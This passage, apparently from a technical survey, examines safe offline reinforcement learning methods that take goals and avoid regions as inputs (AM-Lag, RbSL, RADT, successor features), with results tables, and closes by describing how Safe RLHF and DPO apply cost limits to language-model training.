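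BCRL and FISOR avoid this dependence because their critics predict the safest achievable outcome, whatever the goal. However, a robot may be safest if it stays where it is, so these critics don't predict whether it can reach a new goal within the limit.

### One multiplier averages over goals

Even if the policy and its critics receive the goal as an input, the cost limit may not hold for every goal. Cao and colleagues write the constrained problem with goals drawn from a distribution and a single multiplier λ on the expected cost. If that expectation is also taken over goals, the limit applies only to the average. Suppose half of all trips go to the dock, at a cost of 0, and half go to the charging station, at a cost of 2. The average cost is 1, which meets the limit of κ = 1, but every trip to the charging station exceeds it.

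Now suppose the robot can reach the station either through the hazard, with reward 10 and cost 2, or around it, with reward 7 and cost 0. If it always drives through, the average cost across goals is still 1, so λ can stay at 0. With a separate limit of 1 for each goal, the robot could drive through on only half of its trips to the station. The multiplier for the station would then have to be 1.5, which gives both routes a penalised reward of 7, while the dock would need no penalty.

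The average also depends on how often users choose each goal. If 80% of trips after training go to the station, the same policy has an average cost of 1.6. Hindsight relabelling makes a mismatch between goal frequencies in training and in use likely, because it takes its goals from the places that recorded robots happened to reach.

A designer can avoid the averaging by changing the constraint. Setting κ = 0 removes it, because the limit then applies to every trip. A designer could also set a limit for each goal and train a network to output the multipliers, although networks that do this for individual states have had trouble with oscillation. RbSL, the method of Cao and colleagues, checks the predicted cost for the current goal before each action, so it does not rely on the average alone. Random hazard positions raise the same problem as random goals, since a policy can offset violations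 in crowded layouts with low costs in empty ones.

### Listing the regions in the state

RbSL and a related method called AM-Lag tell a policy about avoid regions by adding them to the state. *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning* (Li and Zitnik, 2025) describes two limitations of this approach. The first is that the network only works for a fixed number of regions. In the paper's maze tasks, the state has 4 numbers for the robot's position and velocity, plus 2 for the centre of each region, so it has 10 numbers with three regions and 14 with five. A network built for 10 inputs can't accept 14, so adding two regions requires training a new network.

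The inputs also omit the size of the regions. In Li and Zitnik's robot-arm task, the cost function assigns a cost when the arm enters a box of width w around the listed centre. If the box is 2w wide when the arm is in use, the network receives the same inputs and chooses its actions in the same way. No training method can remove this limitation, because a policy cannot respond to information that is missing from its input.

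The designer, however, chooses which inputs the state includes. The designer could add each region's width. The state could also have places for ten regions, with the unused places filled by regions far from the robot. The network would then need training examples with many sizes and numbers of regions. Without a width input, a user could cover a square of twice the trained width with four squares of the trained size, but only if the state has places for all four.

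### The data may contain no detour

Even if the dataset includes positions and the network accepts any region, the robot still has to find a way around the paint. Suppose every recorded trip to the dock went through one doorway, and the paint now covers that doorway. The recomputed costs correctly show that every recorded trip would cross the paint, but the records contain nothing about the corridor to the left, which might lead to the dock or to a stairwell. No offline algorithm can determine where the corridor leads without other information, such as a floor plan.

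The same difficulty applies to new goals. Hindsight relabelling can turn any place that a robot reached in the recorded data into a goal, but it can't supply an example of reaching a place where no robot went.

Stitching can build a complete detour from parts of different records. If one robot drove from the start into the corridor and another drove from the corridor to the dock, it can join the two routes. Records of aimless wandering may therefore be more useful for stitching than many skilled repetitions of one route. Li and Zitnik train on trajectories from a policy that acts at random.

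DSRL's trajectories vary in total reward and total cost, which Liu and colleagues compared when they removed near-duplicates. Two trajectories that pass a hazard on opposite sides can have the same totals, so this filter may have discarded one of them. Testing different cost limits requires trajectories with varied totals, but testing new avoid regions would also require varied routes.

### Policies that sense their surroundings

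Even so, many trained policies do cope with new layouts. In the task on Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, a robot must reach a goal among hazards, eight at Level 1 and ten at Level 2. The simulator places the robot and the objects at random in a square 3 units wide at Level 1 and 4 units wide at Level 2. The goal also moves each time the robot reaches it, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom* page, so a policy that had memorised one route would fail.

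The policy works because the robot can sense the objects. It has separate lidars for the goal, hazards and vases. Each produces 16 numbers, for a total of 48 at both levels, so the input does not grow with the number of hazards as it does in Li and Zitnik's mazes. The drawback is that a single reading may have to represent several hazards in the same direction. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* page, all these observations contain only local information about the environment. The policy learns how to move relative to nearby objects, and that carries over to any layout with similar objects.

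A policy can learn this to some degree from a fixed dataset. In tests by Liu and colleagues, BC-Safe, which only imitates safe trajectories, stayed under the cost limit when controlling a simple point robot at both levels. Its normalised reward was 0.43 at Level 1, with a cost of 0.54 times the limit, and 0.29 at Level 2, with a cost of 0.78 times the limit.

Li and Zitnik object that this is not true goal-conditioning, because the robot's goal is always the same lidar reading, the one that means "zero distance from the goal". They are right about the mathematics, but the robot still goes to the new place if a user moves the goal object. The distinction matters more when the robot can't sense what the user has in mind, such as a room that is off limits for the afternoon.

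Even then, a map might make retraining unnecessary. OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, includes code that computes hazard readings from the positions of the robot and the hazards. In principle, a program could use the same calculation to add readings for a hazard that exists only on the map, and the policy would avoid it.

That circle would have to be the same size as the hazards in training, because the OmniSafe calculation uses the hazards' positions but not their size. According to the *Geom* page, the cost inside a hazard is proportional to the hazard's radius minus the robot's distance from its centre, whereas the original Safety Gym used a flat cost of 1. At a distance of 0.1 from the centre, the cost is therefore three times as high for a radius of 0.4 as for a radius of 0.2, even though the readings are the same.

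The policy also depends on which objects had a cost during training. Touching a vase has a cost at Level 2 but not at Level 1. The vase readings have the same format at both levels, so a policy trained at Level 1 would run at Level 2 without any change to the network, but nothing in its training would have discouraged it from hitting vases.

Some problems have no sensors of this kind. Li and Zitnik give the example of cell reprogramming, in which biologists change the activity of genes to turn one type of cell into another. The state in their simulation is a list of which genes are active, and they argue that such a state has no equivalent of a robot's view of nearby objects.

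### Habits of datasets and benchmarks

The strict mathematical limits are therefore few. A policy can't respond to a region that its inputs don't describe, a total cost doesn't show where the costs arose, and a dataset with no detours can't show where one would lead. Most of the other reasons are convention. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, one of the most recent papers in this report, still assumes a single cost function. It also builds the violation function h from the recorded cost, so its hazard critic is tied to the region the original designer chose.

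The main benchmark, DSRL, gives researchers little reason to train a more flexible policy. It tests each method at three cost limits but defines cost the same way in training and testing, so a policy that could adapt to a new kind of hazard would score no better for it. In 2023, Liu and colleagues listed adapting to different safety constraints without retraining as an open problem, and wrote that only sequence models could do it effectively. But the sequence models described in the previous section adapt to a new limit on the same cost, which is much easier than adapting to a new avoid region.

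The convention makes sense because researchers can compare algorithms on fixed arrays and a fixed cost without having to agree on how to describe a region.

### Should the constraint stay fixed?

A fixed constraint also lets people test a policy thoroughly before they use it outside research. Liu and colleagues write that certifying these algorithms as safe will be crucial for their wider adoption, although they don't argue that constraints should stay fixed. If a policy completes 300 independent test trips without an accident, its accident rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, provided that later trips resemble the test trips. A policy that accepts any of 100 goals and 100 avoid regions has 10,000 combinations, and 300 trips for each would take 3 million trips. Testing a random sample of combinations takes far fewer trips, but it only measures the average accident rate and could easily miss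 a few dangerous combinations. Changeable regions also allow human mistakes, such as entering the wrong coordinates or deleting a region that was still needed.

A policy that passed every test may become unsafe if its surroundings change. Li and Zitnik give the examples of a robot assistant in a home where the furniture has been rearranged and a medical model that has to avoid different toxic cell states depending on a patient's risk factors. The medical example is the stronger argument against fixed constraints, because no single set of avoid regions would be right for every patient.

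Retraining for each change is sometimes reasonable. Li and Zitnik report that the earlier methods in their comparison could reach a strong policy within two hours of training on one graphics processor. That is practical for a warehouse that moves its shelves twice a year, even if someone has to repeat the safety tests each time, but too slow for a car that meets a construction zone ten minutes into a journey.

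A CMDP can have several costs with separate limits, so a designer can treat constraints differently. Collisions with people could remain a fixed cost that users cannot change, while construction zones and wet paint could be regions that they add or remove. Li and Zitnik make a related distinction between strict constraints, where any violation counts as failure, and regions such as construction zones, which a car may cross if it has to. A wrong entry for a construction zone would usually cause some delay. But adding a region also sends the robot along routes that it may rarely have used, so tests of the collision constraint would have to include those detours.

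## How do methods that take goals and avoid regions as inputs work, and how well?

Three methods that learn from fixed datasets let a user enter a goal and the positions of avoid regions just before the robot moves. AM-Lag subtracts predicted cost, weighted by a multiplier. RbSL switches to a second policy near danger. RADT imitates recorded trajectories that were labelled with avoid regions after they were collected, and it is the only one of the three that also accepts a new size or number of regions. Successor features instead make the cost critic itself adjustable.

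### The constrained goal-augmented problem

Cao and colleagues add goals to the CMDP and call the result a constrained goal-augmented Markov decision process. The reward r(s, a, g) is 1 if the robot is within a set distance of the goal g and 0 otherwise. The problem is

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t, g)] over policies π(a|s, g), subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ κ.

The avoid region does not appear separately in these formulas because RbSL and AM-Lag include its position in the state s. The state therefore covers a fixed number of regions and omits their size.

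Every trajectory relabelled in hindsight reaches its goal, so the relabelled data contain no example of an action that fails to reach it. A critic trained only on these data can learn to predict that every action will succeed.

### AM-Lag: unseen actions count as failures

*Actionable Models* (Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues, 2021) filled this gap with artificial failures. Its critic Q(s, a, g) predicts the chance of reaching goal g after taking action a in state s, and training sets the target to 0 for actions that the dataset does not show leading from s to g. The algorithm picks these actions at random with probability proportional to exp(Q), so it corrects overrated actions more often. The effect is slight because Q is a probability, which makes the most overrated action at most e (about 2.7) times as likely to be picked as the least. The method deliberately assumes that unrecorded actions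 fail, so the critic learns to rate an unrecorded swerve near 0 even if it would have reached the goal.

Chebotar and colleagues also added goal chaining, a way to stitch together trajectories that had different goals. In the earlier example, one robot drove to a corridor and another drove from there to the loading dock. The algorithm labels the first trajectory with the dock as its goal and uses the critic's prediction at the corridor as the final reward. Once training on the second trajectory has raised the critic's value for reaching the dock from the corridor, that value spreads back to the start of the first trajectory. Their method learned skills on real robot arms from camera images.

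AM-Lag adds a cost penalty, weighted by a multiplier, to this method. Cao and colleagues compared RbSL against AM-Lag, starting the multiplier at 10 and adjusting it with a PID controller. Because Q lies between 0 and 1, a difference of 0.1 in predicted cost initially counts as much as the difference between certain success and certain failure.

### RbSL: a second policy for dangerous moments

RbSL (Recovery-based Supervised Learning) separately trains a goal policy and a recovery policy. The goal policy proposes an action, and a cost critic predicts the cost of taking it. If the predicted cost is at most the threshold κ, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action.

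RbSL trains its goal policy mostly by imitation. If a trajectory ended outside the unsafe area, RbSL relabels it with one of its later states as the goal; otherwise it keeps the original goal. The policy is then trained to copy the recorded actions, with more weight on those that reached the goal quickly or did better than the critic predicted. A further term favours actions with a high predicted reward.

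The recovery policy learns from a narrower dataset. Cao and colleagues remove trajectories that never reached their goal, because random behaviour taught the recovery policy little about safe actions. They also remove some that never incurred a cost, because these contain nothing to recover from. What remains is mostly robots that got into trouble and still arrived. The algorithm then changes the cost of the last unsafe step before an exit from 1 to 0, which makes leaving the area more attractive. Like *Actionable Models*, it pushes the value of unseen actions to zero. The policy is meant to maximise

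Q_r(s, a, g) − λ(Q_c(s, a, g) − κ),

with λ large enough to keep the predicted cost under the limit. (The paper prints this as a minimum, which would make the robot seek out cost.)

The published switching rule has a problem too. The cost critic follows the recursion

Q_c(s, a, g) = c + (1 − c)γ E[Q_c(s′, a′, g)],

which stops counting at the first violation. Its value is therefore a discounted probability and can't be more than 1. The limit in the experiments was 1.5, so an accurate critic would never trigger the recovery policy. The experiments presumably used a different threshold or scale for the switch, but the paper does not give one.

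Cao and colleagues tested RbSL on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point, or lift, push or slide an object to it, with an obstacle at a random position. A cost of 1 applied inside a box slightly larger than the obstacle. They mixed data from a trained expert and a random policy in different proportions, for 14 combinations of task and data. On average, RbSL reached the goal in 73% of episodes and incurred a cost of 1.22. The other four methods, including AM-Lag, succeeded in 42% to 65% of episodes, with average costs of 2.0 to 6.4.

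RbSL's average cost is below the limit of 1.5, but five of its 14 results are above it, the worst at 2.52. All five come from datasets with 80% or 90% random data. RbSL was therefore clearly safer than its rivals, but it reliably stayed within the limit only when much of the data came from an expert or the task was simple. On the sliding task, GoFAR, which ignores safety, reached the goal more often than RbSL with three of the four data mixtures, though always at a higher cost.

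The researchers then moved a trained policy to a real Franka Emika Panda arm without further training. A camera located a green object and a red obstacle, and the arm pushed the object around the obstacle to the goal. The paper illustrates one run and gives no success rate for the real arm. In the matching simulation, RbSL succeeded in 96.7% of episodes at a cost of 0.98. WGCSL, the imitation method that RbSL's goal policy is based on, succeeded in 78.3% at a cost of 1.49.

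### RADT: regions written into the prompt

RADT, the Reach-Avoid Decision Transformer of Li and Zitnik, has no reward, cost function, critic or multiplier. It is a sequence model like CDT, but its inputs describe places instead of amounts of reward and cost. Before the trajectory, the network reads a prompt with these items:

- a success token z, which is 1 if the trajectory that follows stays out of every listed region and 0 if it enters one;
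- a marker that the avoid regions come next, followed by one token per region;
- a marker that the goal comes next, followed by the goal;
- a marker for the end of the prompt.

A region token gives a region's position and size, either as the lower and upper bounds of a box or as the centre and radius of a sphere. A transformer can process prompts of different lengths, so adding a region means adding a token. z is always 1 when the robot is in use.

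Training needs trajectories labelled with avoid regions, but the robots were not avoiding anything when the data was recorded. Hindsight region relabelling assigns regions to the trajectories afterwards, just as hindsight relabelling assigns goals. For each recorded trajectory, the algorithm does the following.

1. It takes the last state as the goal.
2. It draws boxes of random position and size and checks whether any recorded state lies inside one. If none does, it sets z to 1, and otherwise to 0.
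3. It makes a copy of the trajectory and keeps drawing new boxes until the copy gets the opposite label.

Suppose a recording shows a robot driving along the south wall of a warehouse. The same states and actions are an example of successful avoidance if there is a box in the middle of the floor, and an example of failure if the box is against the south wall.

Labels of this kind can teach avoidance because some actions are more common among the successes. Suppose 100 recorded robots, moving at random, passed the same spot and ended in the same place. Fifty turned left, and 40 of those avoided a certain box. The other 50 went straight, and 20 avoided it. If we label every trajectory with that box, the examples with z = 1, where the robot avoided the box, contain 40 left turns and 20 straight moves. A policy that copies these examples turns left two times out of three, compared with one in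 two for the random robots, but it still goes straight the rest of the time.

RADT's network predicts one action and minimises the squared error, which pulls its prediction towards the average of the successful actions, in this case a shallow left turn. If equal numbers of robots had passed the box on the left and on the right, the average would point straight at the box, unless the recent steps in the input indicated a side. Like CDT's cost target, z = 1 records an outcome, so it also marks trajectories that missed a region by luck, which can mislead RADT.

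The network learns very little from a box far from the trajectory. For the robot arm, Li and Zitnik therefore place many boxes where a trajectory's outline curves inward, so that the path seems to bend around them. A second loss term trains the network to predict at each step whether the robot is inside a listed region.

They removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, measuring the share of steps the arm spent inside the box.

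| Version of RADT | Share of steps inside the box |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.049 |
| Trained with the simulator's own boxes, no region relabelling | 0.372 |
| Region tokens without size | 0.464 |
| No success token, trained on successes only | 0.614 |
| No region tokens | 0.619 |
| No success token, trained on all examples | 0.629 |

The successes-only result is surprising, because the failures do not change which actions succeed and a perfect imitator would not need them. Yet without the failures and the success token, the arm did no better than one with no information about the region. The contrast between the two copies presumably makes the network use the region tokens, since it can otherwise predict most actions fairly well without them.

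### Larger boxes

In the main test, a simulated arm had to reach a random point while avoiding a box at a random position. Li and Zitnik made the box passable, so the arm could go straight through it to the goal. All training data came from a policy that moved the arm at random. RADT was trained once, on boxes up to 0.16 wide, while the other methods were retrained on new data for each width. Each cell gives the share of steps inside the box, then the share of episodes that reached the goal.

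| Box width | RADT | AM-Lag, retrained | RbSL, retrained | WGCSL, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.049, 0.99 | 0.011, 0.95 | 0.362, 0.99 | 0.462, 1.00 |
| 0.18 | 0.107, 0.98 | 0.110, 0.95 | 0.484, 1.00 | 0.513, 0.99 |
| 0.20 | 0.164, 0.98 | 0.255, 0.96 | 0.571, 1.00 | 0.588, 1.00 |
| 0.22 | 0.247, 0.99 | 0.387, 0.94 | 0.640, 0.99 | 0.699, 0.99 |
| 0.24 | 0.409, 1.00 | 0.457, 0.96 | 0.701, 1.00 | 0.729, 0.99 |

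RADT reduced cost by 35.7% relative to the best retrained method, according to the paper's abstract. That figure comes from a box width of 0.20, where RADT's cost was 0.164 and the best retrained method's was 0.255. The reduction was similar at 0.22, but only 3% at 0.18 and 11% at 0.24. At the width both methods had trained on, RADT spent more than four times as long in the box as AM-Lag.

RADT responds to boxes larger than any in its training. At size 0.24, it still spent 44% less time inside the box than WGCSL, which does not explicitly account for avoid regions. But an arm that spends 41% or 46% of its steps in the forbidden box is not usefully avoiding it. Part of this failure could be unavoidable, because a box 1.5 times as wide has 3.4 times the volume and, with random positions, may sometimes leave no clear path.

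RbSL did far worse than AM-Lag here, although it easily beat AM-Lag in Cao and colleagues' tests. The random data can't be the whole reason, because RbSL had a cost of only 0.21 per episode on Cao and colleagues' reaching task with purely random data. The obstacles in that task were solid, so a recorded arm could reach the far side only by going around them. Here the arm can pass through the box. RbSL's relabelling rule checks only where a trajectory ended, so it would accept a trajectory that went straight through the box as a good example for the goal policy. That would fit RbSL's near-perfect success rate and high cost, but nobody has tested this explanation.

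The table also doesn't separate the effect of the transformer from that of the relabelled data. The natural comparison would be between RADT and a version of AM-Lag that has the box width in its state and is trained on relabelled boxes of many sizes. Li and Zitnik ran a somewhat closer comparison in a navigation task with two to four rectangles of random size, shape and position, where all the methods trained on layouts like those in the test. RADT spent 2.1% of its steps inside a rectangle, AM-Lag 3.8% and RbSL 5.1%. RADT and AM-Lag almost always reached the goal, while RbSL did so in 41% of episodes.

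### More regions

The maze tests varied the number of avoid regions instead. A point-shaped agent had to cross a U-shaped maze with circular avoid regions in its corridors. RADT was trained with three regions, while the other methods were retrained for each number of regions. Each cell gives the percentage of steps inside an avoid region, then the share of episodes that reached the goal.

| Regions | RADT | AM-Lag, retrained | WGCSL, retrained |
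|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5%, 0.87 | 4.5%, 0.65 | 6.9%, 0.84 |
| 4 | 7.0%, 0.87 | 7.5%, 0.74 | 9.6%, 0.85 |
| 5 | 8.8%, 0.85 | 10.1%, 0.76 | 10.3%, 0.81 |
| 6 | 10.4%, 0.84 | 11.3%, 0.74 | 12.4%, 0.90 |
| 7 | 12.7%, 0.83 | 12.7%, 0.78 | 14.5%, 0.83 |

RADT matched or beat AM-Lag in every row without retraining, which is good evidence that it can handle a longer list of regions. It spent 36% less time inside the regions than WGCSL did when there were three, but only 12% less when there were seven. With 10 regions, RADT and AM-Lag still avoided them about equally well. With 20, when the circles overlap and fill much of the maze, RADT spent 29% of its steps inside a region and AM-Lag 24%, although RADT reached the goal more often. In two harder mazes with dead ends, RADT also reached the goal more often than AM-Lag. The two spent a similar share of steps inside the regions, and RADT's share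 was clearly lower only in one maze with three regions.

RADT needs about ten hours of training on one H100 graphics processor, while the earlier methods need two. Training it once takes about as long as retraining AM-Lag five times, so RADT saves time if the regions change often. Li and Zitnik tested only simple mazes and reaching tasks because methods rarely learn to reach goals from random data in harder ones. For every method, they chose the saved version of the network that best avoided the regions without losing much success, using a simulator that an offline user would not have.

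When experts supplied 30% of RADT's training trajectories, the arm avoided the larger boxes better but reached the goal less often, in only 79% of episodes when the box was 0.24 wide. Li and Zitnik suggest that the experts made wide, cautious arcs around obstacles, which leave too little time to reach the goal when the box is large.

### Reprogramming simulated cells

Li and Zitnik also tested RADT on the cell-reprogramming problem mentioned earlier. Their simulation uses a model of early mouse heart development with 15 genes, each on or off, which gives 32,768 possible states. An action flips one gene. Ten randomly chosen genes then update in turn according to the model's rules, so the same action can have different results. The goal was a state corresponding to the first heart field, a group of cells that forms part of the heart. The dataset had 60,000 random steps.

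In one test, RADT ran 200 times without an avoid region, then another 200 times with the state it had visited most often on the way to the goal marked as a region to avoid. From one starting state, RADT had always passed through the marked state, and it now always took a longer route around it. From another, where chance often led to the marked state, RADT visited it less often. From a third, the marked state was the starting state itself, which RADT could not avoid but left after three steps instead of five. Every run reached the goal.

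This shows that the approach can be used beyond robots and physical spaces. The test was small, though, with one goal and one avoided state at a time, and the relabelling drew its avoid regions from the eight most common states in the data. Versions of AM-Lag and RbSL adapted to this problem often failed to reach the goal, but Li and Zitnik say their simple adaptation doesn't represent those methods fairly.

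### One score or two?

Li and Zitnik score reaching the goal and avoiding the regions separately and do not combine the scores. They call one method better than another if it wins on one measure and is not significantly worse on the other. Otherwise, they call the two incomparable. RADT and AM-Lag are incomparable at a box width of 0.16 because AM-Lag avoids better and RADT reaches the goal more often. RADT is better at a width of 0.20.

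The usual ranking instead compares rewards only among methods that stay within a cost limit. Li and Zitnik object that this puts avoidance first in every application, even when a car may have to cross the region, as with a construction zone. They add that each episode either passes or fails under a limit, so a brief crossing counts the same as a long one. The second objection applies to strict state-wise constraints but not to a limit on average cost, where the normalised cost shows the size of a violation.

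A limit is useful because users eventually have to choose a method. If at most 2% of steps may be inside the box, the only acceptable result in the robot-arm table is AM-Lag at a width of 0.16. If the limit is 20%, RADT is acceptable up to a width of 0.20 and AM-Lag up to 0.18. No method meets either limit at 0.24, and a comparison that only ranks the methods can hide this.

Two separate averages also don't show whether the same episodes succeeded at both. If 90 of 100 trips reach the goal and 90 avoid the region, the number that do both could be anywhere from 80 to 90. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, propose counting the trajectories that reach the goal with a cost within the limit. Li and Zitnik ran a similar check on two of the mazes, ending an episode and counting it as a failure as soon as the agent entered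 a region. In the U-shaped maze, RADT failed in 10% of episodes with one region, 34% with three and 59% with seven. AM-Lag's rates were 11%, 34% and 56%. With three regions, RADT's success rate falls from 87% to at most 66%, so about a fifth of its episodes had counted as successes only because the agent was allowed to cross a region.

The share of steps is also a questionable measure because it depends on the length of the trajectory. A robot that spends 5 of 10 steps in a region scores 0.5, while one that spends 5 of 50 steps there scores 0.1, although both spend the same time there. Li and Zitnik divide by trajectory length because a robot that rushes straight through a region spends few steps in it. For a stairwell, the joint success rate is the right measure. For a construction zone, the number of steps inside and the arrival rate are both useful, and a driver can decide how to weigh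 them.

### Successor features: a cost critic with adjustable weights

RADT never estimates what a new region will cost. Successor features do, by separating where a policy goes from what each place costs. Suppose we can write the cost of a step as a weighted sum of features, c(s, a) = w·φ(s, a). The features φ stay the same, and the weights w define the avoid region. The expected future cost of a policy π is then

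Q_c(s, a) = E[w·φ₀ + γ w·φ₁ + γ² w·φ₂ + …] = w · E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …] = w·ψ(s, a),

where φ_t is the feature vector at step t. The vector ψ holds the successor features of the policy. A critic can learn ψ with the usual recursion, using φ in place of the reward, and w does not appear in it.

Suppose a floor is divided into three patches, each with a feature that is 1 when the robot is in that patch and 0 otherwise. Ignoring discounting, if the trained policy spends 3 steps in the first patch, none in the second and 4 in the third, then ψ = (3, 0, 4). If only the first patch is an avoid region, w = (1, 0, 0) and the cost is 3. If someone spills paint on the third patch and only that patch must be avoided, w = (0, 0, 1) and the cost is 4. If both must be avoided, w = (1, 0, 1) and the cost is 7. Each cost is the dot product of ψ and w, so predicting this policy's cost for new avoid regions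 requires no further training.

But this is the cost of the old policy. A robot could use it to improve by choosing the action with the highest penalised value, w_r·ψ − λ w_c·ψ, where w_r and w_c are the weights for reward and cost. This value assumes that the robot returns to the old policy after one step. If the paint covers a doorway and the old policy returns to that doorway from everywhere nearby, every first step has the same predicted cost, so the estimate is accurate but doesn't help the robot avoid the paint.

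Storing several policies helps an agent act on new tasks. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) presents generalised policy improvement as one way to do this without further training. The agent compares the values of actions under all the stored policies and takes the action with the highest value. If one stored policy passes a pillar on the left and another passes it on the right, paint on the left makes the robot go right. If both sides are blocked, the comparison may still miss a third route that neither policy uses.

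Girstl and colleagues built SafeDSR on this idea, with a multiplier to enforce the cost limit. They trained it online, not from a fixed dataset, in simulated rooms where an agent can move in four directions. In a single room, SafeDSR reached the goal within the cost limit in about 70% of attempts, compared with over 80% for the best multiplier methods. It did best with two and three rooms, succeeding in over 60% and over 30% of attempts respectively, but the researchers had tuned SafeDSR and used default settings for most of its rivals.

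They then moved the avoid region, from a diamond to a larger square, and refitted only the weights for reward and cost. The plotted paths shifted to fit the square. The method also found a path when they swapped nearly all the safe and unsafe areas. Adaptation worked better when the network had first learned its features from random positions across the rooms, because an agent that has avoided an area has few observations of it. A dataset collected by cautious robots would have the same gap. Without this earlier feature learning, further training of the whole network sometimes made the agent worse.

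### From re-evaluation to a new policy

Universal successor features also train a whole family of policies in advance. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the difference between zero-shot evaluation and zero-shot optimisation. The forward-backward method, for example, learns two networks, F and B, whose product predicts how often a policy will visit each state. It also trains, for every vector z, a policy π_z that is best for the reward z represents. When a new reward arrives, the user computes z as the average of B(s)r(s) over the recorded states and can use π_z immediately. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that methods without this link between z and the policy can need a search that takes a lot of computation.

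The average is linear in the reward, so the vector for r − λc is z_r − λz_c, where z_r comes from the reward and z_c from the new cost. The method can also predict the cost of the resulting policy, as the product of F and z_c. In principle, a robot given a new goal and a new region could try a range of values for the multiplier λ in its own predictions and pick the smallest that keeps the predicted cost below κ. This would be dual ascent without any training, but it would be as sensitive to errors in predicted cost as the other offline multiplier methods.

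The best policy under a cost limit can also be random. In the two-route example from the section on multipliers, it takes the short route a quarter of the time. Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) show in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* that standard forward-backward training may produce only deterministic policies. Their version adds a bonus for randomness, and z then also controls how random the policy is. With a bonus of weight 1, the robot would take the short route with probability 1/(1 + exp(4λ − 4)), which is a quarter at λ ≈ 1.27.

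Bagatella and colleagues prove that, if training is exact, this larger family contains a nearly optimal policy for any objective that is a differentiable function of the occupancy measure. One such function is reward minus a smooth penalty for exceeding a cost limit. The user still has to find a good z by trying many vectors and estimating the outcome of each.

### Small regions are easy to lose

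All of these methods depend on features that can express the new region. If paint covers only half of the third patch, no choice of w describes it. A least-squares fit would give the whole patch a weight of about 0.5, so a robot that spends 4 steps in either the painted half or the clean half has a predicted cost of 2. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) describes this as projecting the reward onto the features and using the best policy for the projection. The procedure includes no warning that the projected region differs from the one the user entered.

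Better features reduce the problem, but the fitting method can still produce errors where accuracy matters most. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports that ordinary least squares, the most common way to compute the vector for a new task, can reproduce high rewards inaccurately and so select a worse policy. Least squares can fail in the same way on a small avoid region. If the region contains 1% of the recorded states, predicting zero cost everywhere gives a mean squared error of only 0.01, even though it misses the entire region.

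## How are cost limits used to train language models from fixed data?

Researchers have used the same constrained formulation to make chatbots helpful while limiting harmful responses. The prompt x is the state, and the whole response y is the action. A reward model scores how helpful the response is, and a cost model scores how harmful it is. The limit usually applies to the average cost over all prompts.

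Limiting cost is simpler for a language model than for a robot because an episode ends after one response. The response does not affect the next prompt, so errors in predicted cost cannot spread from later steps to earlier ones. But no simulator supplies the cost, so the cost function has to be learned from people's judgements of harm.

"Offline" also has a slightly different meaning here, because a language model can generate thousands of new responses without harming anyone, as long as nobody acts on them. Human labels are scarcer. The methods below differ in whether they need new responses, new labels or neither.

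### Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score well on the reward model. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) combined RLHF with a CMDP, and they believe they were the first to do so.

Crowdworkers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to commit a crime, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The crowdworkers agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

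The reward model R follows the Bradley–Terry formula, in which people prefer response y₁ to y₀ with probability σ(R(y₁) − R(y₀)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Comparisons determine only differences between scores, so they can't set the threshold for "too harmful". Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the cost model on the safe and unsafe labels, which push the cost of harmful responses above 0 and the cost of harmless ones below 0.

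They wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0 but found this too hard to enforce, so they limited the average cost instead and adjusted a multiplier λ during training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to prompts with images, writes the update as

ln λ ← ln λ + αλJ_C,

where α is a learning rate and J_C is a moving average of cost relative to the limit. Updating the logarithm keeps λ positive.

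Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, in three rounds. Crowdworkers labeled 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. In a separate comparison judged by GPT-4, none of seven fixed penalties from 0.01 to 100 matched the adjustable multiplier's combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. From the second round, the researchers also added prompts that had provoked harmful answers from earlier versions, so the multiplier was not the only cause of the improvement.

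Safe RLHF is not fully offline, because the language model generates new responses throughout reinforcement learning, and people label responses from the model's latest version at the start of each round.

Its average limit also has the weakness described in the first section, since many harmless responses can offset a very harmful one. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

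### Learning from recorded comparisons

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and a language model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises the amount of memory and computation this requires. Many later methods avoid some of this by building on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on recorded comparisons without a reward model or new responses.

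DPO starts from an objective that subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and a reference model π_ref, usually the language model before this stage of training. As in offline reinforcement learning, this keeps the policy close to familiar behaviour. The best policy has the form

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Taking logarithms gives r = β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. The language model's own probabilities can therefore replace the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, and training minimises

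−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]),

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the other one.

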